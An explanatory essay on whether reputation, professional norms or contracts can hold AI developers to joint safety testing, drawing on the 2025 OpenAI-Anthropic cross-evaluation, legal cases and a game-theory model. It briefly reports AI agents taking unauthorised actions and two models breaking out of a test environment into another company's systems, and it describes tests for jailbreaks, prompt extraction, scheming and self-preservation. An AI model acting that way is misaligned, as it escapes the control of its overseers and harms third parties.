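# Whether Norms of Follow-Through Can Hold AI Developers to Joint Safety Testing

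## What joint safety testing involves and how a developer can drop out

In a joint safety evaluation, two or more developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test each other's models, or test them together, for dangerous behaviour. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Dangerous behaviour includes helping a user to do harm, deceiving the model's operators, leaking confidential instructions and resisting shutdown. Developers also test their own models for these behaviours.

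Companies set the terms of joint testing in a shared agreement, which can range from a signed contract to an understanding between two research teams. Agreeing may be easier than following through. A company that welcomed joint testing may become less willing once the other company's testers have found something embarrassing and a product launch is two weeks away. Follow-through means that the company does its agreed part anyway, until both sides have finished the test and reported it.

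### Why rivals would test each other's models

A developer's own tests reflect what its staff thought to look for. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 to understand problems that their own tests may have missed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's tests included specialised areas, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", that OpenAI did not prioritise internally.

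The other reason for joint testing is credibility, since a company that tests its own models has an incentive to judge them leniently. Cooperativa.cl's *Elon Musk propuso "inmediato" testeo mutuo de seguridad* (2026) reported that Musk, the founder of the rival developer xAI, compared this to pupils correcting their own homework when he proposed in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Chinese firms examine one another's models. Two months earlier he had suggested peer review before release, with government stepping in only as a last resort. His most immediate proposal then was only a call between the leading companies every few weeks to discuss safety, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

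Independent organisations also test models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists some evaluations that the research organisation ran in partnership with developers and some, such as its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, that it ran without company involvement. A rival developer, by contrast, brings internal tests built for comparable models and engineers who know from experience where such models break. It also has a useful commercial motive to find faults, but the same motive gives it a reason to exaggerate them.

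### The exercise of August 2025

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. OpenAI called this the first major exercise of its kind between AI companies. Each company used its own tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models, which then powered ChatGPT: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

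Every model in the exercise was already on the market. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI used its internal evaluations with minimal adjustments, and neither company built a common test. OpenAI warned that differences in access to and familiarity with the models ruled out exact comparisons.

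OpenAI's four groups of tests examined whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user pushes against them, whether it resists "jailbreaks" (prompts that try to trick it into forbidden answers), how often it makes up facts, and whether it schemes (roughly, deceives people to achieve some aim). Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse, among other things, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

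Some of OpenAI's findings were favorable to Anthropic, its competitor. In one test OpenAI hid a password in the model's instructions and sent prompts designed to extract it; Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On questions that tested for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI interpreted this as a sign that the models were aware of their own uncertainty, but said it made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more facts.

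In the jailbreak tests, OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to the models in roughly 20 variations each, and an automatic grader scored the answers. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from grading mistakes, because the grader tended to mark tactful refusals as failures. Without that check, Anthropic could fairly have complained about the published score. A tested company can therefore have a good reason to ask for changes before publication, but a company that only wants to hide a result can give the same reason.

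Each company published its findings about the other on its own blog on the same day, and OpenAI linked to Anthropic's report and recommended reading both. The timing suited OpenAI because it had launched GPT-5 earlier in August. In its post, it pointed to that model's improvements in sycophancy, made-up facts and resistance to misuse, which limited the damage from criticism of its older models. Publishing in parallel probably also helped both companies follow through, because a company that withheld its report could expect its partner to reconsider publishing the other.

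### What each side hands over

The exercise required four contributions: access, relaxed safeguards, staff time and consent to publication. Access is the one that worries lawyers. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, a column for investors, describes it as giving a map of a model's capabilities, guardrails and failure modes to the company best equipped to exploit them. A tester also collects the model's answers, and a developer can use a stronger model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation.

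For a model on public sale these drawbacks are modest, since any customer can already collect answers. They are much greater when a model is tested before its public release (pre-deployment testing), because the rival then learns what is coming and how good it is. Technical arrangements may reduce them. Google DeepMind announced a trial of "double-blind" evaluations inside cryptographically secure environments. As the name suggests, the aim is to test a model without either side giving away its secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents these evaluations as a way to build trust in proprietary tests.

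Relaxing safeguards lets the tester see how the model behaves when no outside filter catches the prompt or the answer. It also temporarily gives a competitor a less protected version of the product than paying customers have. Testing takes staff time too, though this seems minor by comparison. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, but grading needed extensive manual inspection, and it wanted more standard tooling. The tested company also needs someone to open accounts, switch off filters and answer questions, and a manager can reassign that person without announcing it.

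Consenting to publication creates a legal risk. If a rival has documented a danger and the company releases the model anyway, there is a written record that the company knew. Musk said that its liability "would be enormous", and Ehsan adds that a company can avoid such a record altogether by staying out of cross-testing. On this account, the company takes on the burden immediately, while the safety benefit is shared among everyone else, each of whom gains only a little. In 2025, two companies were willing to accept such a burden once, on terms that kept it small.

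### The dispute over access to Claude

That same summer, shortly before the launch of GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tool in breach of Anthropic's terms, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Those terms forbid customers to reverse engineer the service or use it to develop competing products. OpenAI had reportedly connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and safety-related material such as self-harm and defamation.

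OpenAI's spokesperson called the decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models. She told Wired that it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety, according to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*.

Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Accounts differ on whether this included OpenAI. TechRepublic took the promise to cover OpenAI specifically, while The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify. The dispute did not stop the joint exercise, whose results appeared a few weeks later, but it exposed a weakness in the arrangement. Requests meant to find safety flaws and requests meant to assess a competitor use the same access and can look identical, and the company being tested decides who gets that access.

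### Where a joint test can stop

A developer can abandon a joint test at five points.

1. Before signing. Talks stall and nobody has broken a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic reached this point in 2026, when they dropped a second, more formal testing deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons.
2. Before access. The agreement exists, but the accounts do not open or the filters stay on.
3. During testing. The company under test revokes access, answers questions slowly, or declares part of the model off limits. A tester can also give up, or move its best people to other work.
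4. Before publication. The results exist and one side disputes the grading, asks for more time, or wants passages removed.
5. Before the next round. Both companies have kept every promise and one of them declines to do it again. No one has breached anything, yet newer and more capable models go without the test.

A developer that drops out midway through this sequence harms its partner most, because by then the partner may have opened its own model to a competitor and received nothing in return. Dropping out at the start does the partner little harm, and the developer can usually give a respectable reason for it.

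A developer could cite competition law as a reason to drop out of joint testing. The American Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and Lawfare suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models in 2025 for fear that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). But two senators had proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain severe risks, so the legal doubt remained.

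### Open withdrawal and quiet non-performance

A developer can drop out by open withdrawal, which its partners can see. It can also drop out by quiet non-performance, staying in the agreement in name while it delays access, narrows the tests or holds back results.

Anthropic openly suspended testing in 2026, though with an outside testing programme rather than a rival's. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after three incidents involving unauthorised actions by its AI agents, and later described the pause in a blog post. Anthropic also briefly paused its own in-house tests of unreleased models. It would be odd to call this a betrayal, since the pause was temporary and the stated reason was safety. Any workable norm of follow-through has to allow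 a company to pause testing if it explains why and later resumes.

Clear examples of quiet withdrawal are harder to find because it leaves the agreement formally intact. The closest example again comes from outside testing. Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits* cites a TechCrunch report in which a partner of OpenAI said it had relatively little time to test the company's newest models, though it did get access and the evaluation went ahead. This is weak evidence of evasion, because a rushed launch would produce the same complaint without any intent to evade, and it is not clear that OpenAI had promised more time. Still, a tester given a few days can report having had access as truthfully as one given two months. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title.

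### Who makes a defector pay

A reputational norm is an expectation backed by the loss of future dealings or trust when others learn of a breach. The penalty comes from those who might deal with the company later, such as a partner that refuses another round of testing or a customer that chooses a different supplier. They must first learn of the breach and care enough about it to give up something themselves.

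Professional norms work on individuals. Members of an occupation enforce them on each other, and someone who breaks them loses standing, job offers or chances to publish. If a safety researcher helped suppress a joint result, researchers at other companies and universities would punish them. But the person who decides to pull out of joint testing may be an executive or a lawyer who has no standing among safety researchers to lose.

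A social norm rests on the approval or disapproval of people whose opinion one cares about, whatever work they do. For a chief executive, these might be friends, employees or the wider public. Their disapproval can hurt even if nobody cancels a deal or withholds a job.

Contractual enforcement means holding a party to its promise through a court or an arbitrator. The injured partner has to bring the case, and the court or arbitrator can then order the other party to pay or to do what it promised.

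In practice, these pressures mix. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI, it cited a contract but enforced the terms itself by closing the account, without going to court. OpenAI responded by appealing to a professional norm, namely what is standard in the industry.

People who want joint testing to last disagree about which of these pressures is sufficient. Some think reputation and professional standing are enough, because the few developers involved will need each other's cooperation again and their researchers know one another, so a developer loses more by quitting than by staying. Others want a signed contract with fixed access, deadlines and penalties, because they expect goodwill to run out when a test becomes expensive. A third group thinks joint testing will last only if an outside authority can require the tests and punish a company that stops, since the parties to a private deal can always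 agree to let it lapse.

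## The case that reputation and professional standing are enough

People who think reputation and professional standing are enough argue from philosophy that developers who start a joint test owe it to each other to follow through, even without a contract. They also argue that a developer that breaks its word will face consequences even if no court gets involved. Support for this second claim comes mostly from older trades, including cattle ranching and diamond dealing.

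### What partners owe each other

In *Walking Together*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1990) asks what it takes for two people, Jack and Sue, to go for a walk together. She thinks it is not enough for each to want to keep walking beside the other and to know that the other wants it too. Suppose Jack absent-mindedly draws ahead. If they only have matching wishes, Sue may be disappointed, but she has no right to complain. If they are out on a walk together, she can call "Jack!" with some impatience, and both understand that she is entitled to.

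Gilbert traces this entitlement to what she later named a joint commitment. Once each person has shown readiness to pursue the goal jointly, both become committed at the same moment. A short exchange is enough, such as Jack asking whether he may join Sue and Sue saying she would like the company. Unlike two people who exchange promises and so make separate commitments, Jack and Sue share a single one, so "no one can release himself from the commitment". *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) restates this as a need for the others' concurrence before anyone leaves early. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert finds the same structure at the core of ordinary agreements.

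Another of Gilbert's examples, which *Intuitions about joint commitment* quotes, resembles quiet non-performance. Ned and a companion are hiking to the top of a hill. Ned has privately decided not to go all the way, but plans to say nothing until they are at least halfway. They meet Pam, and the companion tells her that the two of them intend to reach the top. Gilbert thinks this is still true, because Ned could not cancel their shared intention alone. A developer that has secretly decided to let a joint test lapse is in Ned's position, and on this account it still owes its partner everything it agreed to do unless it asks to be released and the partner agrees.

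Her examples are about people, so applying them to developers assumes that a company can commit itself in the way a person can. She also thinks that outside considerations may lead people to ignore their obligations, and that Sue may say nothing if she knows that Jack flares up at criticism. Laboratory experiments on promises are better evidence of how people behave when keeping their word is expensive. Holding a company to a joint test probably takes more than a verbal rebuke.

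### Business without courts

In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), law professor Stewart Macaulay studied when businesses use contract law, mainly by interviewing 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. He asked 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers about disputes, and none had ever been in a contract case that went through trial. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," a purchasing agent told him. Many deals were not proper contracts. One packaging manufacturer checked a sample of its orders from four years and found that in each year more than half had no agreed terms or no binding contract.

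Other pressures led businessmen to keep their commitments. They widely accepted that one honours a commitment. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for five to 25 years, and a salesman who had to face an angry customer would press the production staff who had caused the delay. Some buyers sent "report cards" on each supplier to the supplier's top management. Most of this is professional and social pressure on individuals, and advocates of this position expect the same kind of pressure to work on AI researchers.

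In the same interviews, all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to do so freely if they covered the seller's major expenses, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept it. A lawyer explained that his clients did not think of cancelling as wrong. So the Wisconsin norm was looser than follow-through. It was closer to an expectation that buyers who changed their minds would pay for what this had cost the seller and stay on good terms. A developer that quits halfway through a joint test would find this norm hard to meet, because it cannot give back what it has learned about its partner's model.

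Ranchers in northern California relied on the law even less. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, Ellickson (1986) studied Shasta County because its board could change who paid when cattle strayed onto unfenced land, and had done so for dozens of areas. He held 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982, with landowners and specialists such as judges, lawyers and insurance adjusters, and checked their accounts against court files and aerial photographs. The legal changes made little difference. Most cattlemen believed that an owner should keep his animals off a neighbour's grass regardless of the law, and the legal specialists knew less about the rules than the ranchers did.

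The ranchers put up with small losses and kept rough mental track of who owed whom, counting fences, water and the volunteer fire department as well as cattle. One man lost hay worth $300 to $500 to a neighbour's herd and turned down compensation, partly because he preferred that the neighbour owe him. When one side owed too much, the other retaliated in measured steps, starting with gossip, which usually worked, and ending, rarely, with a lawsuit. But the neighbour in the hay case, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, seemed to care little about his reputation, and his cattle kept causing trouble. If an industry has only half a dozen companies, even one that cares as little about its reputation is a large share of the group.

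### Diamond dealers and medieval traders

Diamond dealers in New York organised a system for enforcing deals through reputation. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, drew on interviews with dealers and on the rules of the Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. A handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" made a deal binding. Members agreed to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators, who received about 150 a year. The parties settled an estimated 85% of these at a compulsory conciliation stage. The club kept the matter secret if a member paid promptly, but if he failed to comply with a decision within ten working days, it posted his photograph in its rooms and told the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation.

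Bernstein describes each diamond dealer as posting a "reputation bond", which consists of the future profit the dealer would lose by breaking a deal. In her view, dealers obeyed arbitrators mainly for fear of losing that profit, so the arbitrators mattered less than they seemed to. Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among diamond merchants has since eroded, along with their confidence in the industry's arbitration.

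The Maghribi traders, the most famous and most disputed case, were Jewish merchants from the western Muslim world who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt might hire an agent in Sicily to sell his goods, and the agent could report a false price and keep the difference. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* uses letters and other papers from a synagogue storeroom in Old Cairo to argue that the traders controlled such cheating through a "coalition", whose members hired only each other and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

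Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, added a simple mathematical model of the coalition to explain why merchants would punish someone who had cheated a stranger. An agent with a clean record expects years of further work, so he will stay honest for modest pay. A known cheat doesn't expect that work and would need higher pay to stay honest. Each merchant therefore prefers the honest agent out of self-interest, and the boycott continues without anyone having to make a sacrifice.

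Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, went back to the same documents and found no example that showed a coalition at work. They found that Maghribi merchants brought cases before Jewish judges and sometimes Muslim ones, formed partnerships with defined legal terms, and could appeal to the sultan. The authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Greif published a reply within the year, subtitled "Refuting Edwards and Ogilvie". In the later published version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped with informal enforcement, but this is a much smaller claim than the one that made the Maghribis famous. The safest reading is that reputation helped these merchants when it was backed by courts, so they are poor evidence that reputation is enough without them.

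### What the groups had in common

In the three groups other than the Maghribis, members were few enough to know or look up, and they expected to deal with each other again. News of bad behaviour travelled fast, by telephone in Shasta County and by noticeboard in the diamond exchanges. People who lost the group's trust lost something they needed, such as repeat orders, a neighbour's help or a steady supply of stones.

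AI developers match the first two conditions well. Only a handful of companies lead the field, far fewer than the members of the New York diamond club, and each releases new models often enough to need repeated testing. They also deal with each other outside testing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities and threats through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. This gives them something like the ranchers' mental account, though a more limited one.

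The comparison is less certain to hold for how news spreads. If two companies deal only with each other, each needs to know only what the other has done. But for a whole group to punish a breach, Edwards and Ogilvie point out, every member has to hear about it quickly and accurately. Other developers would soon learn that a company had walked out of a joint test, but they might never find out if it had handed over a weakened set of results.

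The comparison with the diamond trade is weakest on exclusion. A dealer shut out of the exchanges is at a serious disadvantage in finding stones, while a developer shut out of joint testing can keep selling its models. Exclusion has failed in the diamond trade too. In the early 1980s the diamond club expelled a member, Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the industry in public but really because dealers disliked the price list he published. Rapaport had broken no deals, so the club could not drive him out of the trade. He sued, the club readmitted him, and he later sat on its board of arbitrators. Bernstein concludes that the industry's norms work only when they convey information that people in the market value. Exclusion from joint testing would likewise work only if someone who matters to the developer cares that it dropped out.

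### A worked example

Economists usually model this kind of self-enforcing agreement as a repeated two-player game. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI developers.

Suppose that each round of joint testing is worth 10 to a developer that does its part and 16 to one that takes its partner's findings and gives nothing back. If the partner catches a developer doing this, the testing ends and that developer gets nothing more. Let q be the chance of being caught, and let d be the weight the developer puts on the next round compared with this one, from 0 (no weight) to 1 (equal weight).

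A developer that always does its part gets 10 now, 10d from the next round, 10d² from the one after, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − d).

A developer that cheats once gets 16 now. With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and it can look forward to the same stream of rounds as before, starting one round later. With probability q it gets nothing more. Staying pays when

10/(1 − d) ≥ 16 + d(1 − q) × 10/(1 − d).

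Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives

10 ≥ 16(1 − d) + 10d(1 − q),

and the right-hand side simplifies to 16 − 6d − 10dq. Rearranging gives d(6 + 10q) ≥ 6, or

d ≥ 6/(6 + 10q).

A developer that plans to cheat in every round until someone notices faces exactly the same threshold.

| Chance of being caught (q) | Lowest d at which staying pays |
|---|---|
| 1 (open withdrawal) | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.545 |
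| 0.2 (quiet non-performance, caught one time in five) | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.923 |

Even a fairly impatient developer does better by staying than by withdrawing openly. Deterring quiet non-performance that partners catch one time in five requires developers to put twice as much weight on the future. For a developer with d = 0.5, staying is worth 20, walking out openly is worth 16, and cheating in secret until someone notices is worth about 26.7, so it would cheat.

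These figures give some support to the case for reputation. A chance of being caught of about one in 15 is enough to deter a patient developer with d = 0.9. Partners would not need to watch everything, provided that the developer does value the future that much.

The weight d may be too low to keep a developer in the arrangement, because it covers both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round worth having. Suppose a developer would put a weight of 0.9 on a next round that was certain to happen, but believes its coming release will decide who wins the market. It may no longer need its partners if it wins, and it may have no business left to protect if it loses. If it sees only a 40% chance that the arrangement will still matter afterwards, d falls to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, just below the threshold for open withdrawal, and the developer withdraws openly. The stakes also raise the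 reward for cheating. If leaving is worth 40 this time instead of 16, the threshold for open withdrawal rises from 0.375 to 0.75.

Diamond dealers seem to have understood both problems. They usually sold the largest stones at public auction, partly because a big enough stone might tempt someone to sacrifice their reputation. They also took precautions where cheating was hard to prove. A buyer who regretted an offer could avoid the seller until it expired, then blame a missed telephone call. So buyers wrote their offers on a sealed envelope, and the seller could accept by writing on the same envelope and having a club director certify the time. Bernstein says dealers used this more explicit form of contract to make up for the weakness of reputation. Supporters of joint testing can copy such devices, but doing so moves them some way towards the position of those who want written terms.

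### Who could punish a developer

In the example, a developer caught breaking its commitment loses only its testing partner. Real developers also have to consider how others see them, and advocates of reputation put much of their hope in that.

Staff can do the most damage quickly. A safety researcher can resign in public, refuse to work on the release or warn friends not to apply, and a company cannot easily replace people whom every rival wants to hire. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI. Within days several industry leaders, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, were saying that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The resignation may not have prompted these statements, but the timing is consistent with the idea that one respected employee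 can influence a whole industry.

If a partner fails to deliver, other laboratories can refuse the next round of joint testing, share less about threats, or announce the failure. They can also put pressure on a rival by going first. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, without waiting for anyone else to agree. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. No contract obliged him to, so this is a good example of a reputational norm producing a promise, though keeping it is much harder.

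A large customer could ask for joint test results before signing a contract, much as the Wisconsin manufacturers graded their suppliers. But most customers probably care more about a model's capabilities and price. They would punish a developer for dropping out of joint testing only if they took it as a sign that the product was unsafe or that the company could not be trusted with their data.

Investors have the most influence when a company needs their money. ABC News reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. A fund asked to buy shares can ask why a joint test stopped, and can offer less if it dislikes the answer. But the fund also wants growth, and might be pleased to hear that a test had not delayed a launch.

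Officials can praise a company, consult or exclude it, and threaten new rules. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government oversight of unreleased models. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol before launching it, but said it did not expect such previews to become standard. The following month, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and some lawmakers called for more regulation, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. A developer may keep its promises partly to avoid giving such lawmakers an argument for regulation. But not all officials press developers for caution. ABC News listed pushback from Trump, competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to slowing development.

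### Musk's proposal

The best-known current version of this position is the peer review that Musk proposed in July 2026. Competitors would get a week or two of early access to each new model, so that they "can keep each other honest". The government would act only if a company reported an unresolved security problem. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready for release, and wanted the scheme to start immediately.

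The plan has strengths when compared with the worked example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models in the month before Musk spoke. If every release counts as a round, the next round always comes soon, and a company that refuses to open its model in July may need a favour from its rivals in August, which keeps d high. The reviewers would also be the people best able to notice anything missing.

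A week or two is very short, however, and a company that opens access four days late has used up more than half of a one-week review and can blame a technical fault. The plan would also require more than the Frontier Model Forum does, since the Forum's members do not show each other unreleased models, and Musk's xAI had not joined the Forum when he made the proposal. He and Altman were arguing online and in court at the time. Musk said they could put their differences aside "for the good of the world", but they had ill will between them, not the years of goodwill that the ranchers and salesmen could draw on. The plan also does not rely on reputation alone, because the government remains a last resort.

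### When exclusion hurts both sides

A strong objection from critics is that a small industry makes bad behaviour easy to notice but leaves few replacement partners. A Wisconsin buyer could split its orders between two suppliers and drop one that let it down. If OpenAI refuses to test with Anthropic, it also loses Anthropic's findings, and there may be only two or three other companies with comparable experts. Both sides know this, so the threat of permanent exclusion may not be believable.

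One answer is to punish less. Shasta County ranchers aimed to get even and then carry on as neighbours. If the partner in the worked example refuses only the next round and then resumes, a developer that walks out openly gains 6 and loses 10d, so staying is worthwhile whenever d is at least 0.6. The partner gives up a single round, which it might well accept. Refusing one round works badly against quiet non-performance. If the partner catches it only one time in five, the cheat loses 2d on average, which is always less than the 6 it gains. Even with d at 0.9, the partner would have to refuse four rounds in a row to deter cheating, and it would lose its own benefits from all four.

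Greif's argument about agents offers another answer, whether or not his account of the Maghribis is accurate. A developer that has held back results once is a worse partner, because nobody can rely on its next report. Other developers therefore give up less than the full value of a round when they refuse to test with it. Staff, customers and investors lose even less by punishing it, since they do not depend on its test results.

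Bringing in more companies also helps, because if one of five developers leaves, the other four can keep testing each other, while an arrangement between two ends when either leaves. But an agreement among the four to shut out the fifth would again raise the competition law problem that the diamond club faced after it expelled Rapaport. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation and later dropped it, but Bernstein found that the club had become much more reluctant to expel anyone. Developers would be legally safer if each decided separately whether to keep testing with the company that quit, although separate decisions are slower and some developers might forgive it.

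None of these answers works well when the developer that quits has the strongest model. Its rivals learn the most from testing that model and have the most to lose if they are shut out. Macaulay noticed the same thing in Wisconsin, where even a company as large as General Motors could depend on one small supplier because it had no time to find another.

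## The case for a signed contract

People who favour a signed contract want a penalty that is less damaging to impose than shutting a developer out. If a developer has to pay for leaving, its partner can collect the money and still test with it later. They accept that reputation matters, but expect it to matter less just before a big release, so they want the companies to settle terms earlier, while both are still keen to test together.

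### What a contract adds

A contract adds exact duties, a judge whom both sides have accepted in advance, and a price for leaving.

Exact duties help most when a company quietly fails to do what it agreed to. A partner that receives four days of access cannot show that it was owed more if the contract says only to "test each other's models", but the shortfall is clear if the contract specifies fourteen days. In the worked example, raising the chance of catching a cheat from one in five to one in two lowers the weight that a developer must put on the future from 0.75 to about 0.55. Careful drafting might achieve some of that without a lawsuit.

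The agreed judge decides what counts as a breach. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, the companies disagreed about what was acceptable, and nobody with authority over both settled the disagreement. The penalty for leaving reduces what a developer gains by taking its partner's findings and giving nothing back, a gain of 16 in the worked example.

### What the companies would have to write down

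The parties would first list, by name and version, the models each must open to testing, and decide whether unreleased models count. They would also need to agree on which safeguards will be removed, how many requests a day the tester may send, and how quickly an engineer must answer questions. Each company should also promise that the model under test is the one its customers use or will use, since it could otherwise pass by supplying a more cautious version.

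Each tester would promise not to keep the other's data or train its own models on the other's answers. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, in September 2026, Musk argued that every test leaves a record and that distillation or theft of intellectual property should show up in the logs, according to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. He is probably right about crude breaches. OpenAI's jailbreak tests in 2025 needed about 1,200 prompts per model, so a tester that sends many times that number would need to explain why. Logs are less useful for showing what a tester learned from a few hundred well-chosen questions.

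A strict ban on keeping data would also hinder the testing. A tester needs the model's answers to defend its findings, and OpenAI's staff had to reread many of them before they discovered that the automatic grader was at fault. The companies could deposit the transcripts with a third party, which would delete them once both reports were out and any dispute was over.

Musk's July proposal gave rivals only a week or two with each new model, so the contract would need deadlines measured in days. A simple rule is to add a day of testing for every day that access opens late. This penalizes the late company only if it has also promised not to release the model until testing ends.

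The contract should define the right to publish just as carefully. The tested company should have time to review the draft and correct errors, but it should not be able to veto publication. The parties could limit deletions to a short list of material, such as instructions that would help someone build a weapon, and print the company's objections beside the findings. If the company disputes the grading, an outside expert could regrade a sample without delaying publication.

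A company that wants to leave should give notice, and its departure should take effect only after both sides have reported the current round. Its duties to protect data and allow publication should continue after it leaves. If a company is accused of a breach, its partner should first describe the problem in writing and allow a set time to fix it. Commercial contracts often allow 30 days, which is longer than the whole test would last under Musk's proposal. Two working days would be more sensible, with an exception for a safety pause that the company explains and later ends.

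Most companies in this position would choose arbitration over a public court. Arbitrators can sit in private, the parties can pick someone who understands the technology, and courts in most countries enforce arbitrators' decisions under the New York Convention of 1958. But a full arbitration can easily take more than six months, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Musk considered even six months a long delay for an industry that announces breakthroughs almost daily. The International Chamber of Commerce offers emergency arbitrators who normally rule within 15 days of receiving the file. Under British construction law, either side can get a decision from an adjudicator within 28 days, which both must obey until a court or arbitrator overturns it. Developers could adopt the same arrangement, with a standing expert who rules in two or three days.

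The lawyers would also have to keep the agreement within competition law. This was a real concern after a proposed class action in September 2026 accused four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development (凤凰网, *新诉讼指控Anthropic、OpenAI等四巨头达成非法协议放缓AI开发*, 2026).

### What a court could do about a breach

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, a payment meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other had performed. If OpenAI stopped testing Claude halfway through, Anthropic would lose the chance to learn about flaws that the remaining tests might have found. But to recover much money, it would have to prove what those flaws were and what they would have cost, which nobody would know because the tests were never run.

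An Illinois appeal court faced a similar problem in *Chicago Coliseum Club v. Dempsey* (1932), after the boxer Jack Dempsey backed out of a title fight planned for 1926. The court refused to award the promoter its lost profits because nobody could say with certainty what the fight would have earned. The promoter could recover only what it had spent between signing the contract and Dempsey's refusal. For a developer, the equivalent would be the cost of some staff time and computing, which is far less than the value of a product launch.

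A court could in theory order the developer to finish the test, but judges seldom force unwilling parties to work together. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket chain had closed a loss-making shop although its lease required it to keep trading there. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to make it reopen. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the parties might keep returning to court to argue about whether the shop was being run properly. An order to cooperate in testing would invite even more disputes, such as over slow answers or the choice of engineer.

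Courts are more willing to forbid an act than to order one. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), an English judge would not order the opera singer Johanna Wagner to perform at the theatre that had engaged her, but forbade her to sing for its rival. A court could likewise stop a tester from using a partner's data. It might also enforce a promise not to release a model before the joint report is out, although few developers would sign one. So a contract protects a developer better against a partner that misuses the access it was given than against one that stops cooperating.

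The parties can avoid the problem of proof by agreeing in advance what a breach will cost. But American courts generally treat an agreed sum as a penalty, and refuse to enforce it, if it is out of proportion to the loss the parties could have expected. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the company that objects must show that the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed. English courts have become more willing to enforce agreed sums. In *ParkingEye v. Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, even though the operator had lost nothing directly. The judges asked whether the charge was out of all proportion to the operator's legitimate interest in having drivers leave on time. Under that test, two developers could defend a substantial exit fee by pointing to their interest in finishing a safety test.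 In California, they would be wise to record how they arrived at the figure.

A right to terminate at will removes most of this protection, because a company that uses it does not breach the contract. Such rights are common. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI told SpaceX that it meant to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. It proposed a shutoff 76 days later, which it described as the longest notice the contract allowed, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). Notice that long would leave ample time to finish a two-week round of joint testing, but it would not secure the next round.

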